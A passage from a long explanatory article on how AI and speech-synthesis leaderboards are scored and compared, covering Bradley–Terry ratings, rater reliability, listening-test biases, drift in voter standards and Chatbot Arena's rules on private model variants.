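| Speech 2.8 HD | 994 ± 6 | 7,834 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini TTS | 943 ± 4 | 15,207 | 5 |
| IndicF5 | 806 ± 3 | 42,130 | 10 |

ElevenLabs V3 and Sonic 3 share second place. Some positions depended on how the text was written. Bulbul V3 Beta was 47 points behind ElevenLabs V3 when the numerals were spelled out, but 4 points ahead when the systems had to read the symbols themselves.

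Anand and colleagues then recalculated the ranking with fewer raters to see how many were needed for a stable order. They aimed for a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full leaderboard. Reaching it took about 200 raters when comparing five systems and about 100 when comparing seven. With 200 raters, about 500 sentences were enough for three systems, and about 1,000 for five or seven.

Seven systems needed fewer raters than five, probably because of the correlation target. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven leaves the correlation at 0.96, while the same swap in a ranking of five lowers it to 0.90. The seven-system ranking could therefore meet the target with two neighbours in the wrong order.

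The scores were much less certain than the order. With those numbers of raters, the 95% intervals were still 17 to 21 points wide on average, so small gaps between neighbours in the ranking were weak evidence of a real difference. Even the ±3 on the full leaderboard may be too narrow, because it is about what 46,000 independent votes would give, and each rater supplied 63 votes on average.

For the invented arena, 100 to 200 raters making 63 comparisons each would give about 6,000 to 12,500 votes. That is more than the 3,920 independent votes calculated above, which leaves some room for correlation between votes from the same rater. The owner might need fewer than 1,000 sentences, because the study spread its sentences over ten languages.

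### Balanced and adaptive pairing

In a balanced design, every system is compared with every other equally often and on the same items, so an unusually hard item affects them all. A MUSHRA test does this by putting all the systems on one screen, and the ITU requires the same number of excerpts for each system. The owner's plan to play 100 lines in all 15 pairings does the same with pairwise votes.

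The Indian study balanced some factors across systems, but not languages. Speech 2.8 HD was tested in only two languages, so its overall score depends on how strong its opponents were in those two. For someone choosing a system for Tamil, the Tamil ranking is more useful than the overall one.

A complete design quickly becomes too large. The owner's plan takes 1,500 votes for six systems, but the same plan for 427 models would take about 9 million. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk add that many of those comparisons would be wasted, because a contest with an obvious winner reveals little about the size of the gap. When each side wins about 50% of the time, a vote provides about three times as much information as when one side wins 91% of the time.

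Arenas can therefore choose pairs adaptively, favouring those that most reduce uncertainty. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) presents a way of choosing pairs that narrows a model's interval with fewer votes than Chatbot Arena's method. Adaptive pairing doesn't by itself bias the scores. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual fit remains valid if the choice of pairs depends only on votes already recorded.

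That holds only if the statistical model behind the fit is right. Suppose A and B each win half of the votes between them, but A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C only 60%. With equal numbers of votes on all three pairs, the program puts A about 24 points above B. If the arena retires C and drops its votes, A and B are level. If it instead collects many more votes against C than between A and B, A's lead grows. So the gap between A and B can change even though neither model has. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model can reorder much of a leaderboard.

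New models add to the problem because their votes come from that month's visitors and prompts. When a seventh system joins the invented arena, the owner could compare it with each of the other six on the 100 fixed lines, for 600 votes, and include some comparisons among the old systems in the same weeks.

### One strength per system

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a single strength, which is a strong assumption because it requires odds to multiply across pairs. If A beats B by odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1. This rule is the pairwise version of Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

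The rule can fail when two systems are very similar. The invented systems D and E differ only in a faint buzz on E, and D wins 65% of the votes between them. But when either is compared with A, whose voice is quite different, most people vote based on the voice. If D wins 40% of its votes against A and E wins 38%, those results put D only about 15 points above E, which corresponds to a 52% win rate for D over E. Voters judge similar systems on the few details that separate them, so the better one wins more often than its results against other systems suggest.

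Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They sorted the pairs of models by how closely related they were, without looking at the votes, and added a multiplier *k* to the score gap:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−k(RA − RB)/400))

For unrelated models, *k* is 1. The estimated *k* was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. With *k* at 1.37, a 100-point gap gives the higher-rated model a win rate of 69% instead of 64%. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models.

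The evidence for the general pattern is good, but the evidence for the exact sizes is weaker. There were only 17 pairs of versions, and their multiplier fell from 1.37 to about 1.2 when the researchers kept the ties. Newer votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.23, 1.21 and 1.16, but there were so few votes that the interval for versions included 1. Topics, launch dates and repeated prompts did not explain the effect. In the 2025 data, the effect was stronger for models that worded their answers alike.

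The correction barely changes the leaderboard. No model moved more than eight points on the main data, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The error matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between the two versions measured the new version's win rate against the old one to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 percentage points, however many were collected, so beyond a few hundred votes only direct votes reduce the error further.

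Related systems could also distort a vote among three clips, an option the owner might consider for short sentences. Bakshi and colleagues had AI judges choose among three answers and found that adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the answer it copied. The shift was small, and less certain when they compared choices on the same prompt. To be safe, the owner should avoid putting two versions of one system in the same trio.

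The study also compared the variance in the results with the variance expected if votes were independent and each model had a single strength. The observed variance was 1.71 times the expected figure in the older data and 1.13 times in the newer data. If the excess in the older data applies equally to all models, the intervals for that data should be about 30% wider than the basic formula gives.

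### When two votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes can be removed to change the leader. Trying every combination is impossible, so its method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the ranking to check whether the leader changes.

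Removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model ranked first. Two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places, and the removed votes were the second-placed version's losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect a score more than ordinary losses do because the ranking model gives them such a low probability.

The researchers chose those votes to do the most damage to the ranking. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random, or about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In other arenas, the top model stayed first every time. The two-vote result mainly shows that the GPT-4 versions were practically tied, which their confidence intervals would also have shown. When ranks took the intervals into account, the researchers had to remove 29 votes to change the top group. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the exercise on several datasets and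 needed about 13 times as many changes on average when they required the intervals to separate.

Huang and colleagues suspect that poor votes and vague prompts are part of the cause. MT-Bench used expert annotators and 80 prepared questions, and its leader changed only after they removed 92 of 3,355 votes. But MT-Bench had only six models, so its leader may have been further ahead. Their basketball results support that explanation. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team, even though game scores don't come from votes.

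The test is still useful as an audit. If two votes decide first place in the invented arena, the owner should read or replay them and report a tie. Deleting them because they look odd would let the owner choose the winner.

### Modelling each rater

A program can estimate how biased and how erratic each rater is. In a model used for the ITU's video-quality tests, a score is the sum of the clip's quality, the rater's bias, and a random error whose size depends on the rater. Fitting this model corrects for someone who scores everything ten points too low and gives less weight to an erratic rater's scores.

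In paired votes, a voter's general strictness cancels out, but voters still differ in consistency. A program can give each voter an ability *a* that multiplies the score gap, much as *k* does for related models. With a gap of 100 points, a voter with an ability of 1 picks the stronger model 64% of the time, one with an ability of 0 guesses, and one with an ability of −1 picks it 36% of the time. *am-ELO* (2025) describes a method that estimates voters' abilities and models' scores together, then filters out voters whose ability is negative or below a threshold.

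This makes sense when there is a right answer, but for preferences, ability measures only how closely a person agrees with the overall ranking. In the earlier example of two camps, the program may give the 40% who prefer F negative abilities and remove them, which is the same mistake as screening out people with unusual taste. *am-ELO* also suggests rewarding annotators in proportion to their ability, which would encourage them to guess what everyone else likes. The estimates need more votes per person than most arena visitors cast.

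Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk use such statistics more cautiously. In a video experiment with 18 observers, their program gave one person an outlier score of 2.72, above the usual limit of 1.5. They compared that person's choices with everyone else's, found that the person disagreed about three methods but otherwise answered similarly, and kept the data. The owner of the invented arena could estimate consistency from known-answer checks and repeated pairs, which don't penalise unusual taste.

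### From intervals to ranks

Operators turn scores and intervals into ranks in several ways. In the rule that Huang and colleagues describe for LMArena, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Anand and colleagues used the same principle, which is how two systems came to share second place. TTS Arena sorts by the lower end of the interval. Suppose a seventh system, G, has just joined the invented arena and won most of its first votes:

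| System | Score | Interval | Rank by score | Rank by separate intervals | Rank by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (new) | 1,075 | 1,015 to 1,135 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 1,060 | 1,045 to 1,075 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1,030 | 1,020 to 1,040 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Sorting by score puts G first on little evidence. Sorting by the lower end of the interval prevents that, but puts G below B even though G has about a 93% chance of being the better system. This order depends on the number of votes as well as quality, so G can rise just by getting more votes. It suits readers who want a safe choice, but sorting by score and checking the intervals is better for readers who want the most likely order.

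TTS Arena also labels new models "Preliminary" until they have 300 votes and pulls their scores slightly towards the average, an adjustment that fades as votes come in. Both precautions are sensible because, even if all its opponents' scores were known exactly, a model of average strength would have an interval of about ±68 points after 100 independent votes and ±39 after 300.

Separate intervals are good evidence of a difference, but overlapping ones don't show that two systems are equal. If two independent scores have equally wide 95% intervals that just touch, the chance of so large a gap between equal systems is only about 0.6%. Bradley–Terry scores also move together, because a change in one system's score shifts its opponents' scores. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore calculate the uncertainty of the gap itself:

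variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

In their example, the two variances are 0.431 and 0.683 and the covariance is 0.486, so the variance of the gap is 0.142. Ignoring the covariance would give a variance of 1.114 and overstate the standard error almost threefold.

With many systems, some gaps will look significant by chance. The ITU calculates that ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. For the 15 pairs in the invented arena, the chance would be about 54%. The ITU recommends first testing whether the systems differ at all, then making a few planned comparisons with a correction for multiple testing. In Hochberg's method, the experimenter starts with the weakest result. If it passes at 5%, all results count as significant. If not, the next weakest must pass at 2.5%, the one after that at 1.7%,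 and so on.

The owner could also publish a small table showing, for each of the 15 pairs, how often one system scored higher than the other when the program resampled the voters and refitted the scores. Readers would understand "97% for A over B" and "58% for C over D" more easily than a list of overlapping intervals.

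## Comparing scores across months and across leaderboards

In 2018, the developers of Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system, reported a mean opinion score of 4.53 out of 5. Other researchers reported 4.20 for it in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests had different listeners, sentences and training data, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) suspect that part of the drop came from listeners hearing Tacotron 2 alongside increasingly better systems.

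### How the other samples change a rating

People tend to use the whole rating scale, however good or bad the samples are. To measure this range-equalizing bias, Cooper and Yamagishi took 187 systems (some of them recordings of natural speech) that listeners had already rated in one large test. They sorted the systems by score and split 200 new listeners among four smaller tests, which covered only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 systems and reused speech samples from the original test.

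In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many samples a 1, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points. The largest drops in the other three tests were between 0.89 and 1.11 points. Even without the poor systems, listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they had only partly adjusted their use of the scale.

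The narrow test was also better at separating similar systems. Of the 55 pairs among the top 11, two differed significantly in the original test and 25 in the narrow one. Someone who wants to rank a few excellent systems should therefore test them without weaker ones, although the scores can't be carried over to another test.

Even when tests share a reference and anchors, a score can depend on what else is being rated. In *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* (Zieliński, 2015), 120 inexperienced listeners rated filtered versions of a jazz-rock excerpt in a MUSHRA test. Half of them heard mostly good versions and half heard mostly poor ones, but everyone rated the same hidden reference and the same two standard anchors. The middle anchor's average score differed by as much as 27.3 points between the groups, while scores at the two ends of the scale barely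 changed. Listeners tend to space their scores evenly, so when most versions are good, those versions take up much of the scale and the middle anchor gets a lower score. Balyka and Zielinski later tested about 120 more listeners and found that this effect distorts the scale more than labels such as "good" and "fair" do. Both studies used inexperienced listeners, and experienced assessors might give steadier scores.

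Zielinski, Rumsey and Bech concluded from a review of such biases that listening-test results are relative, not absolute. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025), Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues advise reviewers that mean opinion scores from different papers or separate tests can't be compared meaningfully. Researchers who want to compare their system with a rival should include the rival in their own test. For example, if the invented system A scores 72 in a laboratory's March test, and a new system, G, scores 75 in an October test that doesn't include A, those scores don't show which system is better.

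### Votes on models that never changed

Most arena votes avoid this problem because the voter only has to choose the better of two samples. A "both are bad" vote is an exception, since the voter has to judge both samples against their own standard. Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's public voting log, which ends on 14 August 2024, to investigate whether that standard changes over time.

The analysis kept only votes between two frozen models, meaning either dated versions such as gpt-4-0314, which the vendor offers as unchanging, or open models with fixed published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. The analysis then followed the verdicts on each pair over time, so better models joining the site couldn't directly affect the result.

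| Change per month, in percentage points | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. Few pairs lasted the whole period, and 92% of the votes came from 2024, so the long trend comes from combining many overlapping pairs. But 14 pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

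Voters' choices between the two models were much steadier than their use of "both are bad". Over the seven and a half months in 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. The 95% interval for that share allows for a change of at most 1.9 points either way. The 2023 evidence is less reassuring, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models.

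A rise in "both are bad" votes can still change a leaderboard's scores if each one counts as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes and another 19% of all votes are ties. If "both are bad" rises from 10% to 24% of votes, the gap between the models shrinks from 84 points to 67, even though the stronger model's share of decisive votes hasn't changed. If the operator counts only decisive votes, the gap stays at 120 points.

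### Stricter voters or harder prompts

Chen and colleagues conclude that people became pickier. Among 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter, which a changing mix of voters can't explain. The rise was 2.30 points a month when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes. Newcomers were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. The log identifies voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people.

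Seeing a strong model in the previous vote did not make the next verdict harsher. This suggests expectations changed slowly, perhaps as people got used to better AI.

The main alternative explanation is that people began to ask harder questions. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompt's language, length and subject and for automatic difficulty labels, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. It was 1.30 on easy, single-message English prompts. But the log contains no prompt text, and the labels are coarse. Regular visitors may have learned to ask questions that expose weak models, which would also produce a rise within the same voter. On prompts that recurred often, the closest thing in the log to fixed test material, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but there were so few votes that the true figure could be zero.

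Changes to the website or to how companies ran the models are less likely to explain the rise. It was still at least 1.03 points a month after the researchers adjusted for every recorded change to the voting page, and 1.16 for models whose answers stayed about the same length.

Even if the voters did change, the votes can't show whether they raised their standards or just read more closely. The votes also can't show that better models caused the change, because the average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly with time. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The data end there, so they can't show whether voters have kept getting stricter.

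### Correcting with frozen pairs

The rise in "both are bad" votes was similar for most models, so an operator can measure it on some pairs and subtract it from others. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes only from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, "both are bad" had risen significantly for 17 of the 18 models, so someone tracking each model separately might have thought that all 17 had got worse. After the correction, three still showed a significant rise and one showed a significant fall.

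The correction removes any change that affects all pairs alike, including harder prompts or a new page layout. This makes it useful when nobody knows the cause, but it also means that a successful correction doesn't prove the voters changed.

Suppose the invented speech arena has a "both are bad" button, and its owner keeps systems B and C frozen. The new system G arrives in June, and the owner wants to compare it with D, which voters compared with B in January.

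| Share of "both are bad" | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| B against C (frozen pair) | 15% | 23% |
| D against B | 16% | |
| G against B | | 20% |

Adjusted to January's standard, G does better than D. Lower shares are better, and G has 20% against D's 16%. But the share for the frozen pair rose by 8 points between January and June, and subtracting those 8 points from G's share gives 12%.

One frozen pair gives only a rough correction. If each figure comes from 500 votes, the 8-point rise is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and the corrected difference of 4 points between G and D is uncertain by about 7. The owner would need about 2,900 votes on the frozen pair in each month to measure the rise to within 2 points. Spreading those votes over several frozen pairs would be better, because any one pair may be unusual.

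Subtraction also fails for very good systems, since a share of 5% in June would become −3%. The owner can correct the odds instead. The odds of "both are bad" for the frozen pair rose from 15:85 to 23:77, a factor of about 1.7. Dividing G's odds by 1.7 gives a corrected share of about 13%, and the same division turns a share of 5% into 3%.

A frozen model still has to answer new prompts, so Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed prompts with saved answers would be a stricter check. This is easy with speech. The owner can save B's and C's clips of the 100 fixed lines and mix them into each month's votes, without playing regular visitors the same clip twice. The owner should also track how often B beats C. If that rate changes, voters' tastes have shifted, and a correction for strictness won't fix that.

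Publishing both figures makes sense. G's corrected 12% is useful for tracking progress since January, but a company choosing a voice today needs to know that current listeners reject both clips 20% of the time.

### Rescaling by anchors

Listening tests already contain fixed comparison points, so it is tempting to use them to put two tests on one scale. The experimenter chooses a standard value *a* for the anchor, sets the reference to 100, and moves everything else in proportion:

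rescaled score = a + (score − anchor) × (100 − a) / (reference − anchor)

Suppose the anchor scores 20 and the reference scores 95 in one test, while in another the anchor scores 30 and the reference scores 90. With *a* set to 25, the average of the two anchor scores, a system that scores 65 in the first test and one that scores 66 in the second both get 70 after rescaling.

In the MUSHRA standard, the ITU says that experimenters may add anchors to the two standard ones to show how the systems compare with well-known quality levels, but should not use these additional anchors to rescale results between tests. Zieliński's experiment supports this advice. The two groups rated the reference and the low anchor almost the same, so the formula would hardly change either group's scores, and the 27.3-point gap in the middle of the scale would remain.

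Schinkel-Bielefeld and Leschanowsky (2015) found in *How Much Is the Use of a Rating Scale by a Listener* that listeners adjust when the anchor's quality changes, but by no more than 60% of the change. They warn that even a 5-point variation in the anchor makes scores from different tests difficult to compare.

Lechler and colleagues at Cisco limit each screen to six signals, so they split larger sets of codecs into several tests and rescale the scores to combine them. They set the reference to 100 and the anchor to its average over three tests, then adjusted the other scores to fit. They warn that the choice of codecs for each test can affect the scores. An informal listening test supported the merged results, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

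*MUSHRA-1S*, another Cisco paper, reduces the influence of other systems by testing one system at a time, always with the same reference and anchor. It recommends this method for tracking quality over long periods, with scores adjusted so that the reference and anchor keep constant values. After such an adjustment, scores were within 3.4 points of those from an ordinary MUSHRA test for three versions of the Opus codec, and within about half a point for four codecs that Cisco was developing.

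The choice of anchor still affected the ranking. When the anchor was Opus at 6 kilobits per second, the codec Stablecodec scored below another codec, ESC, in both the original test and a repeat. When the anchor was Opus at 9 kilobits per second, Stablecodec scored above ESC. The researchers couldn't fully explain the reversal. Rescaling can't correct it because the formula preserves the order of systems within a test.

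Rescaling is therefore reasonable when two tests have the same reference, anchor, sentences and kind of listener, and a similar mix of systems, so that they differ mainly in how generously people scored. For example, an experimenter could rescale scores after splitting systems A to F over several screens in one study. Rescaling would not be reasonable for comparing a March test of mostly weak systems with an October test of mostly strong ones, or for checking whether a system meets a contract's minimum score.

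The experimenter can check whether scores from different months are comparable by including the same two mid-quality systems in every test. If one of them scores 58 in March and 70 in October after rescaling, and chance can't account for the difference, the experimenter shouldn't merge the two months' results.

### Linking two leaderboards

Arena scores from different sites have arbitrary starting points, but systems that appear on both sites can connect them. Suppose a second invented arena ranks A, B, C and a system called H that the first arena doesn't have:

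| System | First arena | Second arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 1,235 | 135 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,130 | 130 |
| C | 950 | 1,075 | 125 |
| H | | 1,180 | |

The shared systems score 130 points higher on average in the second arena, so H's 1,180 converts to about 1,050 in the first. If each score is uncertain by 16 points, as in the Speech Arena snapshot described earlier, the converted score is uncertain by about 21.

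Adding or subtracting a constant converts scores correctly only if the gaps between systems are the same size on both sites. An arena with more careless voters has smaller gaps, as the earlier example of random votes showed. Suppose the shared systems have 1,100, 1,000 and 900 points on one site and 1,180, 1,100 and 1,020 on the other, where the gaps are only 80% as large. A new system with 1,260 points on the second site converts to 1,160 if the owner only subtracts the average difference, but to 1,200 if the owner also stretches the gaps to match the first site. The two conversions differ most for systems far above or below the shared ones, where the link is least reliable.

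Converting scores between TTS Arena and the Speech Arena also works only if both measure the same thing, which means voters must treat "more human" and "more natural" as the same question. If two scales rank the systems differently, as the clarity and similarity scales did in HeyGen's tests, no constant can convert scores from one to the other.

The voters and prompts should also be similar. In the earlier invented example, F's lead over A grew with the share of sentences that contained numbers or abbreviations. If the sites differ in that share and both A and F are shared systems, the score gap between the sites will be different for A and F, so the owner can see the problem. But if only H misreads numbers, the gap can be the same for A, B and C, and the converted score for H will still be wrong. The shared systems must also be the same versions with the same voices.

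It helps if the systems used to link two tests range from poor to excellent. Cooper and Yamagishi compared the scores of their top 11 systems in each new test with their scores in the original. The correlation was 0.85 in the test of 93 systems, but only 0.42 when listeners heard those 11 alone. The 11 systems had nearly tied in the original test, so chance probably caused much of the disagreement. Whatever the cause, a link that depends on a few nearly equal systems would be unreliable.

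Scores from different months of a single arena are also linked by the models that remain on the site. Fitting old and new votes together assumes that voters' preferences between the same two models don't change over time. The votes from 2024 support that assumption for Chatbot Arena as a whole, though an average over many pairs can hide opposite changes in some of them. If an arena removes its older models, it can no longer link scores this way or check whether preferences have changed.

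When a decision depends on whether H is better than A, it's safer to collect direct votes between them, as Cooper and colleagues advise speech researchers to test rival systems together.

### Do arenas and controlled tests agree?

It is still unclear how closely an arena's ranking matches a controlled test's ranking of the same systems. Lechler and colleagues found agreement between experts and online workers, but those workers took a screened MUSHRA test rather than voting in an arena, so the finding doesn't answer this question. HeyGen's narration test and Artificial Analysis' controlled board both put ElevenLabs ahead of Cartesia, but that is only one pair of systems, and their order on the board was uncertain.

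*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) treats live arenas and controlled preference studies as separate sources of evidence. They note that arena votes reflect the site's own users and prompts, while controlled studies are costly to repeat and cover few systems, prompts and raters. They give no figure for how well the two agree.

A useful comparison would have to separate chance differences from real disagreement. The owner of the invented arena could split its voters into two random halves and see how well the two rankings match, then do the same with the laboratory's listeners. If the arena's ranking matches the laboratory's about as well as the halves within each group match, there is no sign of real disagreement. With only six systems, swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94, so it would be more informative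 to count how often both methods rank the same system higher, using only pairs that both separate clearly.

The owner should also keep the question and the clips the same, because rankings by faults and by preference can differ even when both are correct. To find out what laboratory control adds, the owner could have ordinary users answer the arena's question about the same clips in a quiet room with good headphones. Any clear difference from the arena's ranking would come from the listening conditions or who took part.

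## Setting entry rules, the test plan and the report

The invented speech arena has compared the same six systems from the start. In a real arena, companies decide which models to enter, and some want to see their scores before the public does. The rules for entering and leaving can therefore change a ranking even if every voter listens carefully.

### A codec test with fixed entrants

In the winter of 2003–04, 3GPP, the group that writes standards for mobile phone networks, used MUSHRA tests to choose audio codecs for streaming and multimedia messages. 3GPP's *Audio codec selection tests* (2004) contains reports from eight listening laboratories. Before listening began, written plans fixed the candidates, the processing, the experiments and each laboratory's share of the work. In one set of tests, assessors heard 12 recordings in ten versions each: three candidate codecs, two existing codecs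 for comparison, three anchors and two references.

T-Systems, the host laboratory, supplied the processed files. The laboratories at France Telecom and NTT-AT didn't know which codec was which, so they sent their raw scores to another laboratory for statistical analysis. This separation is useful when interested parties help to run a test, such as Fraunhofer IIS, another of the eight laboratories, which develops codecs.

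The plans didn't prevent every mistake. NTT-AT found that some file names were missing from its training sessions, and filled the gaps itself because corrected files didn't arrive in time. France Telecom warned that in the tests with simulated network faults, each codec had been tested with a different pattern of errors, which ruled out a proper statistical comparison. Because both laboratories reported these problems, readers know which results to treat with caution.

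Such tests are slow. France Telecom's 15 listeners spent about two hours on each of five tests, spread over several days. That pace is acceptable when the list of candidates is fixed, but Arena recorded new leaderboard entries on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026.

Arena also changes its method while votes are coming in. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and planned to add such votes going back to March. It also had to correct for an advantage that models had when the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. The correction is sensible, and Arena has logged its changes publicly since July 2025, but readers can't tell whether a score changed that month because of the votes or the method. Publishing the ranking under both the old and new methods for a few weeks would show them.

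### Private variants, exposure and removal

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how Chatbot Arena treated its entrants. It combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard.

They traced 27 private variants to Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google between January and March. Meta's total rises to 43 if the separate board for image understanding is included. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified the makers by asking the anonymous models who had built them, and models sometimes get this wrong. Meta's lead may not be typical, since the three months included a major Meta launch.

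Each extra variant brings its maker more prompts. When Cohere entered three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles in a day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.

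This data is probably valuable because visitors repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To see what a company could gain, the researchers trained a small model on different mixtures of data and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the arena. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when trained without arena data and 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, so the training seems to have improved its performance on arena prompts rather than its general ability.

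Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped entering 205 of the 243 models in battles, although its public list of retired models named only 47. This happened to 88% or 89% of the open models and 80% of the proprietary ones, a smaller gap than the one between the two groups in data.

Removing a model can make scores misleading if the prompts change afterwards. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was removed in 2023 keeps a score based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. If removals leave no chain of comparisons between two groups of models, the Bradley–Terry formula can't place both groups on one scale.

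### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these criticisms. The operators reply that any provider may submit as many variants for private testing as the site has capacity for, and that their policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. In their view, large laboratories submit more variants because they develop more. They say they tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, including image models. But they promised to state explicitly in the policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that smaller companies could easily have missed this option.

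The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena disputes a figure of 8.8% for their share and puts it at 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models separately, at 29.7%. Together they make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

The operators say they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a good reason for a website to do this, but the practice also gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

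They also point out, correctly, that the training experiment used an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, with no human votes. The experiment shows that arena data helps on prompts like the arena's, but it doesn't show how many points a company would gain on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena answers that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. Singh and colleagues would agree that it is noise, since their complaint is that a company may publish the higher score.

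### How much the best of ten gains

Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the company publishes only its best score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average.

| Equally good variants | Average gain from publishing only the best score |
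|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Another 15 points would have moved the tenth model up to third on Arena's text board for 16–22 November 2026. It had 1,501 points, and the top four had 1,527, 1,520, 1,513 and 1,511, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

Getting the standard error down to 10 points takes about 1,200 independent votes per variant, and more votes shrink the gain from picking the top-scoring variant. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the same calculation gives a gain of about 14 points. LMArena estimates 11 points for that case.

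Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, about 50 points for 20 variants in their detailed account and about 100 points for ten variants in a summary. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. A company testing 20 equally good variants would gain 50 points only if each score had a standard error of about 27 points, which means fewer than 200 votes per variant. The smaller estimates are therefore more realistic for the gain from luck alone.

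Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error does too, the best of ten scores is about 22 points above the average. About half of that gap comes from real differences in quality and half from luck. LMArena is right that it is good to help a company find its best model, and the only problem is that the published score includes the luck.

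The selection effect disappears if the operator discards the votes that the company used to make its choice and counts only new ones. If the operator keeps 1,200 old votes and adds 2,000 new ones, the effect shrinks from 15 points to about 6.

### The present rules at Arena

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test several anonymous variants, subject to the site's capacity. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, reports the results privately to the company and removes the variant, unless the company withdraws it sooner. After a release, Arena keeps the score marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The policy doesn't specify whether Arena then drops the old votes.

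Public models face stricter rules. Once Arena starts testing one, it won't pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. A company that wants a score on the board shortly before release must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks, keep it available for at least 30 days, and confirm in writing that the released model will be the one Arena tested.

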